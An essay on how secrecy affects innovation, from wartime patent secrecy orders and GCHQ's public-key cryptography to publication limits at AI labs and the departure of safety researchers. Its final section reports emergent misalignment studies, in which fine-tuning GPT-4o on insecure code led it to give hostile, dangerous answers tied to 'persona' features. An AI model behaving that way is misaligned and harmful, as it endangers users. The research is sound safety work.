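Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in the archives, and 6,353 of these had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret much longer. He measured follow-on invention by counting citations, which are the earlier patents an examiner lists as related work when judging a new application.

Officials chose important inventions to hide, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would make secrecy look good for an invention. The secret patents later received about two and a half more citations than others of the same class and year, against an average of 4.6.

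The common release date offers a way round this. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from the spring of 1945 for only a few months. The orders delayed the grant of 1940 applications by about two and a half years beyond the usual wait, and had no measurable effect on the delay for those filed in 1945. For each filing year t, let d(t) be the gap between secret and comparable open patents in the chance of ever receiving a citation. The gap has two parts:

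d(t) = q + s(t),

where q is the advantage that secret patents had because officials picked important inventions, and s(t) is the effect of staying secret for as long as that year's applications did. If officials applied the same standard throughout the war, q cancels when we subtract one year from another:

d(1945) − d(1940) = s(1945) − s(1940).

Since s(1945) is close to zero, the result is roughly the harm done by several years of secrecy. Most releases came in 1945, though some were earlier. If officials had instead released the inventions one at a time, they might have started with the least important, or with those whose owners complained most, and the length of secrecy would have depended on the invention itself.

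The calculation assumes that officials did not become more selective as the war went on, and Gross found no sign that they did. The share of reviewed applications that they ordered secret rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945, which suggests that their standards, if they changed, became looser. Looser standards would make the calculation understate the harm. Gross also examined 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed but not ordered secret. If something other than secrecy had changed how sensitive inventions fared during the war, these patents should show a similar pattern, and they do not.

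### Less work built on the hidden inventions

The effect appears only among patents whose owners had no research contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that ran much of America's wartime science. Among these patents, secret ones filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable patents to receive any citation, while those filed in 1945 were 6.4 points more likely, as one would expect of inventions that officials had thought important. The difference of 12.9 points is large given that 86 percent of patents receive at least one citation, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 22 points.

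Gross detected no effect for contractors, and the difference for all owners together is too small to distinguish from zero. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to others, especially military suppliers, so their inventions were less isolated. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the harm Gross measured is specific to certain kinds of firm rather than a general effect of secrecy.

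Secrecy reduced citations from other firms but not from the owners' own later patents, as we would expect if outsiders did not know about the inventions. Patents kept secret for less time were more likely to be cited by patents filed three or four years after them, but the difference then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not cause people to forget the original ones permanently.

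Citations are an imperfect measure here because the Patent Office began printing them only in February 1947, so Gross also traced words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Among owners without contracts, new words from secret patents filed in 1940 spread less in later titles than other new words did, but those from secret patents filed in 1943 and 1944 did not spread less. He had only 561 words, so this is supporting evidence rather than a precise second estimate.

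### Firms that left the field

Gross also asked whether secrecy changed what the affected firms did next. He looked at firms and other patent owners that had patented in a technical field before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order in that field during the war. He compared them by the share of their wartime applications in the field that officials had ordered secret.

After accounting for pre-war patenting, an owner with all its applications kept secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in the field in 1946–50 than one with almost none kept secret. The gap was 30 points in 1951–55 and about 25 in 1956–60. Owners without government research contracts account for most of this, and the effect was much stronger for those with fewer than 20 pre-war patents. Some owners temporarily stopped patenting.

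This evidence is weaker than the evidence on citations because it does not use the common release date. The secrecy rates also depend heavily on how many applications an owner filed. Every owner in the comparison had at least one secrecy order, so an owner that filed a single wartime application in a field has a rate of 100 percent, while one that filed twenty and had one kept secret has a rate of 5 percent. High rates are therefore more common among owners that did little in the field during the war, and these owners might have left it anyway. Gross allows for permanent differences between owners, but not for a firm that happened to be in decline in the early 1940s.

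Firms that stopped patenting may have continued to invent but kept the results as trade secrets. Gross thinks they did less research, since the effect was strongest among small firms, and large firms are better placed to switch to trade secrets. In 1945 some of the officials in charge feared that peacetime secrecy orders would lead inventors to hide their work.

To learn whether the secrecy orders kept products off the market, Gross searched five editions of a catalogue from Du Pont, then the country's largest chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. The catalogue listed about 10 percent of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed. The 1944 and 1946 editions listed almost none of the terms from secret patents, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. Du Pont or its suppliers and licensors lost some sales, although customers may have found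 substitutes elsewhere.

### What the orders protected

The orders also seem to have kept the inventions secret. Gross compared how often new technical words from secret patents and from open ones appeared in other patents and in the books Google has scanned. Until 1945 both sets were about equally rare. Then the words from secret patents became much more common and stayed so. Words from patents that officials had reviewed but not kept secret had no such rise in the scanned books.

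This is good evidence that the American public did not read about the inventions. It is weaker evidence that Germany and Japan did not learn of them, since spies do not publish what they find and German engineers had their own radar. Military classification and press censorship also hid many of the same subjects, so the patent orders were only partly responsible for the secrecy.

Secrecy orders first hurt inventors and firms that had no government customer and could not sell what they had made. They also hurt companies that would have built on this work, usually without those companies knowing it. The government could still use any invention that an owner offered to it. Some large firms may have gained because secrecy held back their rivals. The country lost whatever follow-on work nobody else did, and Gross could not estimate how much that was. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew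 quickly both before and after the war, which suggests that the overall damage was limited, but there is no comparable group of fields to show how fast they would have grown without the orders.

### Secrecy orders in peacetime

Congress made the system permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Orders now last a year unless the agency renews them, and owners can appeal. Secrecy orders are much rarer now, with 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015.

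De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that the government had kept secret and later released. Because nobody can cite a secret patent, the researchers counted citations to the older patents on which the secret inventions had built. Suppose two older patents from the same year and field had received equally many citations, and an inventor then improved on each. If the government hides one improvement and publishes the other, any difference in how the two lines of work develop may come from the secrecy.

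They matched 505 such older patents with 1,244 similar ones, using only orders that lasted more than three years. During the secrecy period, the older patents behind a hidden invention received 1.35 fewer citations than the others, a 41 percent reduction from an average of 3.31. The gap was 45 percent when they extended the count to five years after the release. With a statistical model better suited to small counts, the first reduction was 29 percent.

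In the same study, orders that lasted less than a year had no detectable effect. They hid nothing that would otherwise have been public, because American patents in those years became public only when granted. This suggests that secrecy caused the decline, but officials may have renewed orders mainly on inventions with narrow military uses, which would have attracted less civilian follow-up work anyway. The decline was at least as large among companies that did no research for the Defense Department, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

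De Rassenfosse and colleagues estimate a larger effect than Gross, but they compared secrecy with publication in peacetime, while Gross compared long secrecy with short secrecy for the same kind of invention, during a war when research was heavily funded. In both studies, the harm fell mostly on other inventors. The later study excluded foreign citations, so much of the lost work would probably have been American, and the country that kept the secrets was itself harmed.

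### Publishing sooner, with the patent intact

A secrecy order prevents an invention from being either published or patented, so it is hard to tell which loss does the harm. For most inventors, a 1999 American law changed only when their applications became public. Before it took effect, applications stayed confidential until the patent was granted, on average about three and a half years after filing. From 29 November 2000, the Patent Office published them after 18 months. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing that it would harm inventors. Congress let applicants opt out if they gave up foreign protection.

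Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 American applications with "twin" applications for the same inventions in Europe, where the patent office had always published applications after 18 months. Once the American office began doing the same, American patents received 14.7 percent more citations over ten years, relative to their twins, and received them sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less and applicants abandoned fewer applications, so inventors probably duplicated each other's work less often. Publicly listed firms with substantially greater exposure to the change raised their research spending by 4 percent.

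The estimate of how much sooner publication came fell from about two years in the 2022 paper to about one and a half in the version Hegde and colleagues published in 2023. The estimated effect on citations may be too low, because European readers, and any American who looked, could already see the twin.

The patent owners in this case kept their legal rights and could later claim royalties from anyone who had used a published invention before the patent issued, so disclosure hurt them much less than it would hurt a laboratory relying on secrecy alone. Even so, companies innovated less when the law revealed more of their own work to competitors, and more when it revealed more of their rivals' work. A study described by IESE (2026), a Spanish business school, also concluded that some of the law's measures had hurt the innovating companies they were meant to help. Secrecy before the law had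 therefore harmed a firm's competitors more than the firm itself.

### Scientists cut off after 1914

The First World War separated scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany, Austria and the other Central powers. After the war, the Allies extended the separation until 1926 by excluding scientists from the Central powers from international associations and conferences. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used this break to measure the value of access to other people's work.

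After 1914, scientists cited less recent work from abroad, and the titles of papers from the two camps became less alike. Iaria and colleagues found that scientists who had relied on leading foreign research published less, introduced fewer new scientific terms and contributed fewer terms that later appeared in patents than scientists who had relied on leading research at home. The decline was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent. The most prolific scientists had the largest decline, and less work earned a Nobel nomination.

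Nobody had classified the research, and a blockade and a boycott are broader than a secrecy order, so the size of the effect can't be applied directly to secrecy orders. But the barrier clearly harmed the side that imposed it. The Allies meant to punish German science, and their own scientists lost access to it. A side that hides its results will be harmed in this way only if others respond by hiding theirs, or if secrecy keeps its own people from reading outsiders' work and talking to them.

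### Encryption without a shared secret

The evidence from the wartime patents is averaged over thousands of inventions. Public-key cryptography is a single invention that two groups made independently, one in secret and one in public, so we can compare what each did with it.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, which somebody had to deliver. For an army or a government with thousands of users, delivering keys was expensive and risky. James Ellis, a cryptographer at GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, was looking into this problem in 1969. In his 1987 account, *The History of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalled that, like everyone else, he had thought a shared secret was unavoidable.

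He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report. It proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only a jumble, but the receiver knew the noise and could subtract it. Because the receiver helped encrypt the message, the sender did not need to know any secret. In January 1970 Ellis showed in an internal paper that something similar was possible for ordinary encrypted messages, but he had no practical method.

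Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician trained in number theory, joined GCHQ in September 1973. A colleague described the problem to him, and by his own account he solved it in about half an hour.

1. The receiver picks two prime numbers, P and Q, and announces only their product, N. Neither prime may divide the other minus one.
2. The sender turns the message into a number M smaller than N, raises M to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder, C.
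3. The receiver finds a number P′ such that P × P′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by Q − 1. Raising C to the power P′ and dividing by Q then leaves the same remainder as M does.
4. A matching calculation with P and Q exchanged gives the remainder of M when divided by P. The two remainders together identify M.

With P = 5 and Q = 7, N is 35. If the message is 2, the sender calculates 2 to the power 35, divides by 35, and sends the remainder, 18. The receiver's P′ is 5, and 18 to the power 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. For the other prime the power is 3, and 18 cubed leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The only number below 35 with both remainders is 2. It is easy to factor 35, but nobody knows a practical way to factor a well-chosen number hundreds of digits long, and without P and Q an eavesdropper cannot calculate P′.

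Cocks's friend and colleague Malcolm Williamson tried to find a flaw in the idea and instead, in 1974, found a different method, which let two people agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ shared the work with the National Security Agency (NSA), its American counterpart, and told nobody else.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the general idea of public-key cryptography, and the key-agreement method that Williamson had found, in November 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, which is Cocks's method with an exponent that the receiver can choose. GCHQ did not acknowledge its work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

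### What GCHQ and Britain gave up

GCHQ lacked confidence in the method. When Williamson wrote up a simpler version of his method in August 1976, he explained that he had delayed partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory. He had no proof that it was secure, and nobody has one today. Cryptographers trust these methods because many capable people have tried to break them in public and failed.

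Researchers quickly tested the public methods. Ralph Merkle and Hellman proposed another public-key system, and Shamir broke its basic version in 1982. In 1977 the inventors of RSA offered a $100 prize for decoding a message protected by a 129-digit number, which Rivest estimated would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers decoded it in 1994 with better mathematics and borrowed computers. RSA remained usable, but its users learned that they needed longer numbers. GCHQ had skilled mathematicians who could try to break Cocks's scheme, but far fewer than there were outside the agency.

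The outsiders also found more uses for the idea. Diffie and Hellman proposed digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message and whether someone has altered it. The early GCHQ papers that Britain released contain no such proposal. A military network mostly needs secrecy and can rely on its chain of command to settle who sent an order, but a bank dealing with strangers needs proof. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982, Ellis hinted that the Americans had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had.

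GCHQ had a practical reason for doing little with the method, because the computers of 1973 were too slow to make it convenient. The NSA, which had the same papers and more money, also left it unused for years. Mass use came in the 1990s, when people began buying things over the internet. Publishing Cocks's paper in 1973 would have started public research about three years sooner, but it would probably not have brought forward the cheap processors and the network that made the method valuable.

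The money Britain could have made from public-key cryptography is easy to overstate. Stanford and MIT obtained American patents, and the company that sold RSA changed hands in 1996 for more than $200 million. But publishing alone would have earned Britain nothing, and it would have prevented anyone from patenting the method. Britain would have had to file for an American patent before publishing, and the US Supreme Court had rejected a patent on a computer algorithm in 1972. MIT filed in 1977 and waited until 1983 for its grant. Britain might have won a patent with patience and good lawyers, but GCHQ would also have had to take an interest in selling to the public, which was not its job.

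### What publishing would have cost GCHQ

GCHQ had two conflicting duties, to protect British communications and to read other countries'. Public research would have improved the protection, but any foreign government could have used the published method to make its own messages harder to read. Losing even a few intelligence sources in the middle of the Cold War would have been serious, and GCHQ could not have undone the publication if the damage proved worse than expected.

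American officials worried about the same thing. In 1978 the government placed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had tried to patent. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within a few months.

No public record shows which foreign messages GCHQ would have lost the ability to read by publishing, so we can't compare that loss with the benefits. But secrecy could have protected GCHQ's sources only until the Americans published the same ideas, less than seven years after Ellis's idea and less than four after Cocks's method. GCHQ went without outside testing and follow-on work for those few years, then benefited from both once the Americans had published. On that evidence, the early secrecy was a reasonable decision and did Britain modest harm.

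The secrecy from 1977 to 1997 is harder to justify. Foreign governments could already read about the method in published work, so GCHQ was protecting only the fact that it had invented the method first. The agency reportedly considered releasing the story in 1987 but held back during the government's fight to suppress *Spycatcher*, the memoir of the former intelligence officer Peter Wright. As with Colossus, the delay mainly deprived the inventors of recognition.

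## Talent: what researchers accept in order to publish, and how closed AI labs recruit

Ellis and Cocks accepted that nobody outside the intelligence agencies would hear of their best work. Other researchers might refuse such a job, as the Defense Science Board suspected in 1970, or want more money for it. An employer that forbids publication may therefore have to pay higher wages, accept weaker staff, or both.

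### Several offers to the same scientist

Companies that allow publication hire different people from companies that forbid it, so comparing their salaries is misleading. Suppose an able biologist could earn $100,000 in a job that let her publish or $120,000 in one that did not, while a weaker biologist could earn $70,000 or $85,000. If the able one takes the job that allows publishing and the weaker one takes the job that forbids it, jobs that allow publishing will seem to pay $15,000 more, although either biologist would earn more in a job that forbids it.

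The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing job offers made to the same person, which held ability constant. Biologists finishing their first postdoc often receive several firm offers before accepting one. Stern's main sample was 164 offers to 66 biologists, according to Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a lecture at MIT. For each offer he recorded the starting salary, whether the employer allowed publication and how strongly it rewarded publishing, and whether the scientist could continue her postdoctoral research.

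Employers may also gain from open science, since staff who publish stay in touch with their field, and they may share that gain with the scientist. In a simplified notation, the model that Williams presented gives the wage as

w = γb + γ(fg − a)S.

Here γ is the scientist's ability, and b is what each unit of ability is worth to any employer. S is 1 if the job allows open science and 0 otherwise. Open science brings the employer an extra gain of g, of which the scientist receives a fraction f in pay, and a is the value she places on taking part. Open jobs pay less only if a is larger than fg. The discount Stern could observe is a − fg, so scientists may value open science more than the discount suggests.

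Offers that allowed more open science paid less. Economists usually quote Stern's discount for permission to publish as roughly a fifth to a quarter of salary, so an employer that forbids publication would have to pay the same person about 25 to 33 percent more. The result held when Stern left out academic jobs. It disappeared when he compared salaries across different people, as expected from the example of the two biologists.

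Sixty-six people in one field is a small sample. Stern's method also assumes that jobs which allowed publication did not differ in other ways he didn't record, such as how interesting the work was. He used starting salaries, which leave out company shares, and at AI companies shares can be worth far more than the salary. Scientists may also accept lower pay because publications help them get their next job. An employer that pays very well can make up for that lost career benefit more easily than for lost recognition.

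### The third who would give it up for nothing

*The Price of Silence*, an early summary by Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach, describes asking 1,400 junior life scientists directly for the lowest salary each would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in how much publication they allowed. The difference between a person's answers for two jobs is the extra pay that person would want for giving up publication. Stern's method gives an average, whereas this one shows how widely people differ.

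Researchers differ a great deal in how much pay they would want in return for giving up publishing. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates and found that some would not give it up at virtually any price. Among those most likely to go into industrial research, over a third would give it up for free. Candidates wanted more pay if they cared about recognition from their peers or about contributing to society, and less if they cared about money.

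A secretive employer doesn't have to offer the average extra pay that researchers want for giving up publishing. If it has 100 jobs and 300 suitable candidates, and a third of them don't mind secrecy, it can fill every job without paying extra. But candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who had trained at top institutions, asked for more to give up publishing. Sauermann and Roach warned that recruiting people who cared little about publishing might leave a firm with less able staff, and that firms were unlikely to attract top scientists without letting them publish.

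These are answers to hypothetical questions from people most of whom had never held an industrial job, and a candidate loses nothing by turning down an imaginary salary. People also lean toward industry or academia before any employer makes an offer. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry cared less about academic science and more about salary and access to resources. In AI the most important resource is computing power, and a few companies own most of what a researcher needs to train the largest models.

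### Apple changes its rules

By 2015 academics were complaining that Apple's AI researchers attended conferences but did not present their work, and they blamed the company's secrecy for its trouble in hiring. In October 2016 Apple recruited Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon University to direct its AI research. That December he told a leading machine-learning conference that Apple's staff would be free to publish. Their first paper, on making synthetic images realistic enough to train image-recognition software, came out the same month.

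Apple later hired well-known people, including John Giannandrea, who had run search and AI at Google. But it also grew, spent more and had more work to offer, so publishing may not explain these hires. Nobody has published a comparison of how many candidates turned Apple down before and after it began letting researchers publish. Publishing also didn't stop rivals from hiring its researchers. In 2025 Meta hired away Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's main AI models, with a package reportedly worth more than $200 million.

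### DeepMind tightens its rules

Google DeepMind became famous for published research such as AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but it has since become more restrictive about publishing. Seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The lab also held back some strategically sensitive papers for six months. One researcher quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* could not imagine the lab "putting out the Transformer paper for general use now". Eight people at Google wrote that paper in 2017, and it introduced the design behind ChatGPT and most of its rivals.

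DeepMind withheld other research besides valuable techniques. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* lists research that showed Google's own models performing worse and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing.

The best figures on DeepMind's staffing come from Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Its share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom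 Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers thought the rules might have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

The ratio of hires to departures can fall even if departures don't rise. A lab that loses 100 people a year has a ratio of 12 to 1 if it hires 1,200 and 2 to 1 if it hires 200. Google told Axios that fewer of its AI staff left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90 percent of people offered AI jobs there accepted, according to *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). These are the company's own figures, and the acceptance rate leaves out people who never applied, but the figures fit slower hiring better than a rise in departures.

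Zeki's figures don't establish the net loss it also reported of specialists in language models and in systems that also handle images or sound. These specialists made up 19.2 percent of DeepMind's leavers and 15.6 percent of its joiners, but if DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it gained about 31 of them for every 19 it lost. In that case, the lab was still gaining these specialists, but more slowly than other kinds of staff.

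Publication was also one of many things that changed. Current and former staff told Nolan about cash offers from rivals, shares in companies that had not yet gone public, and frustration that Google was behind. Several people who spoke to Axios blamed Google's April 2026 deal to let the American military use its technology. A former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab were "suddenly" being asked to build products. That complaint is about the freedom to choose one's own work, which a lab can grant or remove whatever its publication policy. Stern's measure of open science also combined the freedom to choose one's work with the freedom to publish.

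Most people who left DeepMind did not go anywhere more open. In the year to August 2026, 25 percent of them went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models and most of their training methods secret, although Anthropic publishes a good deal of safety research. Someone who mainly wanted to publish would have had little reason to choose them. Openness may have attracted some people, since Zeki named Mistral, a French company that has released the weights of many of its models, alongside Anthropic as a main gainer from DeepMind's decline in Europe.

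DeepMind also uses noncompete clauses to protect its knowledge. They bar some departing employees from working for a competitor for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). California, where most of DeepMind's American rivals are based, does not enforce such clauses. Noncompetes slow the spread of secrets and delay departures, so the exits of 2026 may partly reflect decisions made the year before. They may also deter recruits who expect to change jobs, though nobody has measured how many.

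### What closed labs offer instead

The most secretive labs are not struggling to hire, which suggests that limits on publishing don't keep the best people away. In Zeki's data, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers in 2025 for every one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. Both companies are young and growing fast, which raises the ratio, but they could not have grown so fast if capable people had refused to join them.

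Academics have made the same choice for years by leaving universities, where they could publish nearly everything. The Information reported in June 2026 that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, was urging academics to stay out of Big Tech and publish openly, partly because the leading labs now release less of their research. His appeal would be unnecessary if researchers already avoided closed labs.

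Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper, shows how little publication can matter to a leading researcher. He left Google in 2021, when it still published freely, after the company declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. Google brought him back in 2024 in a deal worth billions of dollars, and in June 2026 he left for OpenAI. His seven co-authors had also left Google by 2023, while it still published freely, because they wanted to build companies and products.

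Safe Superintelligence is the most extreme case. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. The company said it would release nothing until it had built a safe system more capable than people, and it reportedly asked job candidates to leave their phones in a signal-blocking case. By the spring of 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion, with at most a few dozen employees. It needed very few recruits, and Sutskever's reputation attracted them. Its secrecy did not stop Meta, a richer competitor, from hiring Daniel Gross, one of the founders, in 2025.

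Sutskever and Shazeer became known through published papers, and so did John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold and moved from Google to Anthropic in June 2026. A famous scientist can stop publishing without much harm to their career. Somebody who joins a closed lab at 25 may have little to show another employer ten years later, and employers may find it harder to recognize talented people whose work they haven't seen. If so, closed labs are benefiting from reputations made when research was more open, and the harm from secrecy will come later. This is a guess, because the most secretive period of AI research is only a few years old.

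### Compartments at OpenAI

Secrecy can also waste the time of people who have already accepted a job, as Feynman thought it had at Los Alamos. In mid-2024 OpenAI began dividing its work into "information tents." Only staff cleared for the project that became o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, could discuss it in shared parts of the office, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which draws on a Financial Times report of July 2025. Some staff found the rules almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person said, and the company later refined them. It also put its most sensitive technology on computers without an internet connection. OpenAI called these measures part of a broader investment in security, not a response to any single incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

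City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* states that the tents frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. This is plausible but anecdotal. To test it, OpenAI could compare similar projects inside and outside the tents, or the same team before and after it relaxed the rules. No lab seems to have published such a comparison. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, only months after the tents began, so they did not cripple its work. But as with the atomic bomb, the work might have gone faster without such restrictions.

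The tents also protect against only some kinds of copying. OpenAI believes that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on answers from OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. Keeping engineers from talking to one another does not prevent this, because anyone who can buy access to a model can collect its answers. Tents are more useful against a spy or a dishonest employee. American prosecutors have charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies.

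### People who study the risks

A lab could keep nearly all its engineers and still lose many of the few people who study the harm its models might do. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on how ready the company and the world were for AI that could match people at most intellectual work, left in October 2024. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that so many people now reviewed the company's publications that he could not publish on all the topics he cared about. He had helped write the publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable, but for him they "have become too much". He also wanted to be independent and felt he had done much of what he set out to do there. He could not say which reason mattered most.

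Two months earlier, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very capable AI. He estimated that half of the about 30 people working on the safety of such systems had left. He said he could not speak for all of them, but he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was close to building such AI and not ready to handle it.

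In 2025 at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team reportedly quit because the company had grown reluctant to publish unwelcome findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. One was Tom Cunningham, who joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. In his parting message, he accused the team of becoming a propaganda arm of the company. According to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025), OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. Capacity linked the wider departures of senior researchers to a shift of resources from long-term research to ChatGPT.

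Brundage and Cunningham, the two people named here who objected to limits on publishing when they left, both studied AI's effects on society rather than how to build better models. The surveys may help explain their objections. Sauermann and Roach found that people who wanted to contribute to society required more pay to give up publishing, and research on the dangers of AI helps society mainly if other developers and governments can read it. Such research is also more likely than other work to embarrass the employer, so a reviewer has more reason to block it.

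When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticize it, or else lose shares that he estimated at about 85 percent of his family's wealth. He refused. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI said that it would not enforce them, and he kept the shares. He was defending a right to criticize rather than a right to publish papers, but he acted like the PhD candidates who would refuse to stay silent for almost any amount of money.

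Publishing explains only some of these researchers' departures. Jan Leike co-led an OpenAI team working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He resigned in May 2024 because he thought safety was losing out to products, and then joined Anthropic, another closed lab. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, told Axios that he had resigned over Google's military contracts.

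When researchers leave OpenAI, the company doesn't lose everything they know. Cunningham's new employer has tested OpenAI's models, and Brundage thought policy research was often better done outside a lab. He was less sure about safety and security work, which depends on model access that outsiders seldom get.

### Who can afford silence

Most recruits seem to want money, shares or computing power in return for accepting limits on publishing, and the largest companies can afford all three. If Google paid 3,000 researchers an extra $1 million a year each to accept those limits, it would cost $3 billion, less than 2 percent of the $190 billion that Axios reported the company was on track to spend in 2026. Even if Stern's discount is several times too small for AI researchers, the expense would be minor for a company of that size.

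Secrecy would hurt recruiting much more at an employer without that kind of money. A government laboratory with fixed pay scales cannot outbid OpenAI, and a small company may not have enough computing power to make up for the lack of publications. Letting staff publish is one of the few ways such employers can attract researchers. This may explain why Apple's secrecy seemed so damaging in 2015, when its competitors offered both good pay and the right to publish, and why the same degree of secrecy does much less harm now that the leading labs have all become more closed.

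The effect of losing people who study risks is harder to measure. Kokotajlo counted around 15 such departures from OpenAI, far too few to affect a ratio of hires to departures. But a lab that loses them for this reason keeps the colleagues who were more willing to stay quiet, so its managers may hear less about faults in their own models.

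## Outside examination of closed AI models: what it found and what access allowed

Outsiders can still tell a closed lab about faults in its models after its more outspoken staff have left, if the lab lets them examine the models. Since 2025 several groups have examined closed models and published what they found, usually with some account of what the developer let them see. Developers learned things from this work that their own staff had missed, though staff at OpenAI had already noticed the most serious fault of 2026.

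### Levels of access

Anyone who pays for a closed model can ask it questions and record the answers. The answers can show that the model sometimes behaves badly, but rarely why. The company can also replace the model or close the account at any time.

Some developers let customers retrain a model through an interface, a process called fine-tuning. The customer uploads a few thousand sample questions with the desired answers. The company's servers adjust a copy of the model's weights to fit these examples, and the customer can use that copy without seeing the weights. Researchers can therefore run experiments by training two copies on different examples and comparing them.

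An outsider who can read the same internal records as a company's staff can check the company's claims about itself, which using the product does not allow. These records include test transcripts, unredacted risk reports, and the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before it answers. Companies often hide the chain of thought from customers or show them only a summary.

Anyone with a model's weights can run it without filters and measure its internal activations. Closed labs keep this access for themselves, but outside researchers have it for models whose weights are public, such as the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Government testers sometimes get partial access to a closed model. They don't hold the weights, but they may use a version with fewer safety restrictions or test with the company's filters switched off.

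### Training on insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which reports a result they found by accident while studying whether models can describe their own trained habits. Using OpenAI's interface, they retrained GPT-4o, then the company's main model, on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The examples did not mention that the code was unsafe. The retrained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. It did so about a fifth of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected.

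According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model with public weights. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the change. The models seem to have generalized from the kind of assistant that would give a user unsafe code without a warning.

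OpenAI's own researchers followed this up in June 2025 with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had access to GPT-4o's internal activity, which they separated into many "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing. A feature linked to morally dubious characters had become more active in the retrained models. Raising it artificially in a normal model made the model misbehave, and lowering it in a retrained one reduced the misbehaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples brought a retrained model back to normal.

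Betley's group could not have done this with GPT-4o, because the interface shows only a model's answers. Outsiders did similar work on models whose internals they could examine. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes studies in which separately retrained models had changed internally in nearly the same direction, and its own experiments suggest that this direction exists before retraining. However, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that most of the 200 features that changed most had no obvious connection to alignment, although in every model the features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play grew stronger and those for refusal and empathy grew weaker.

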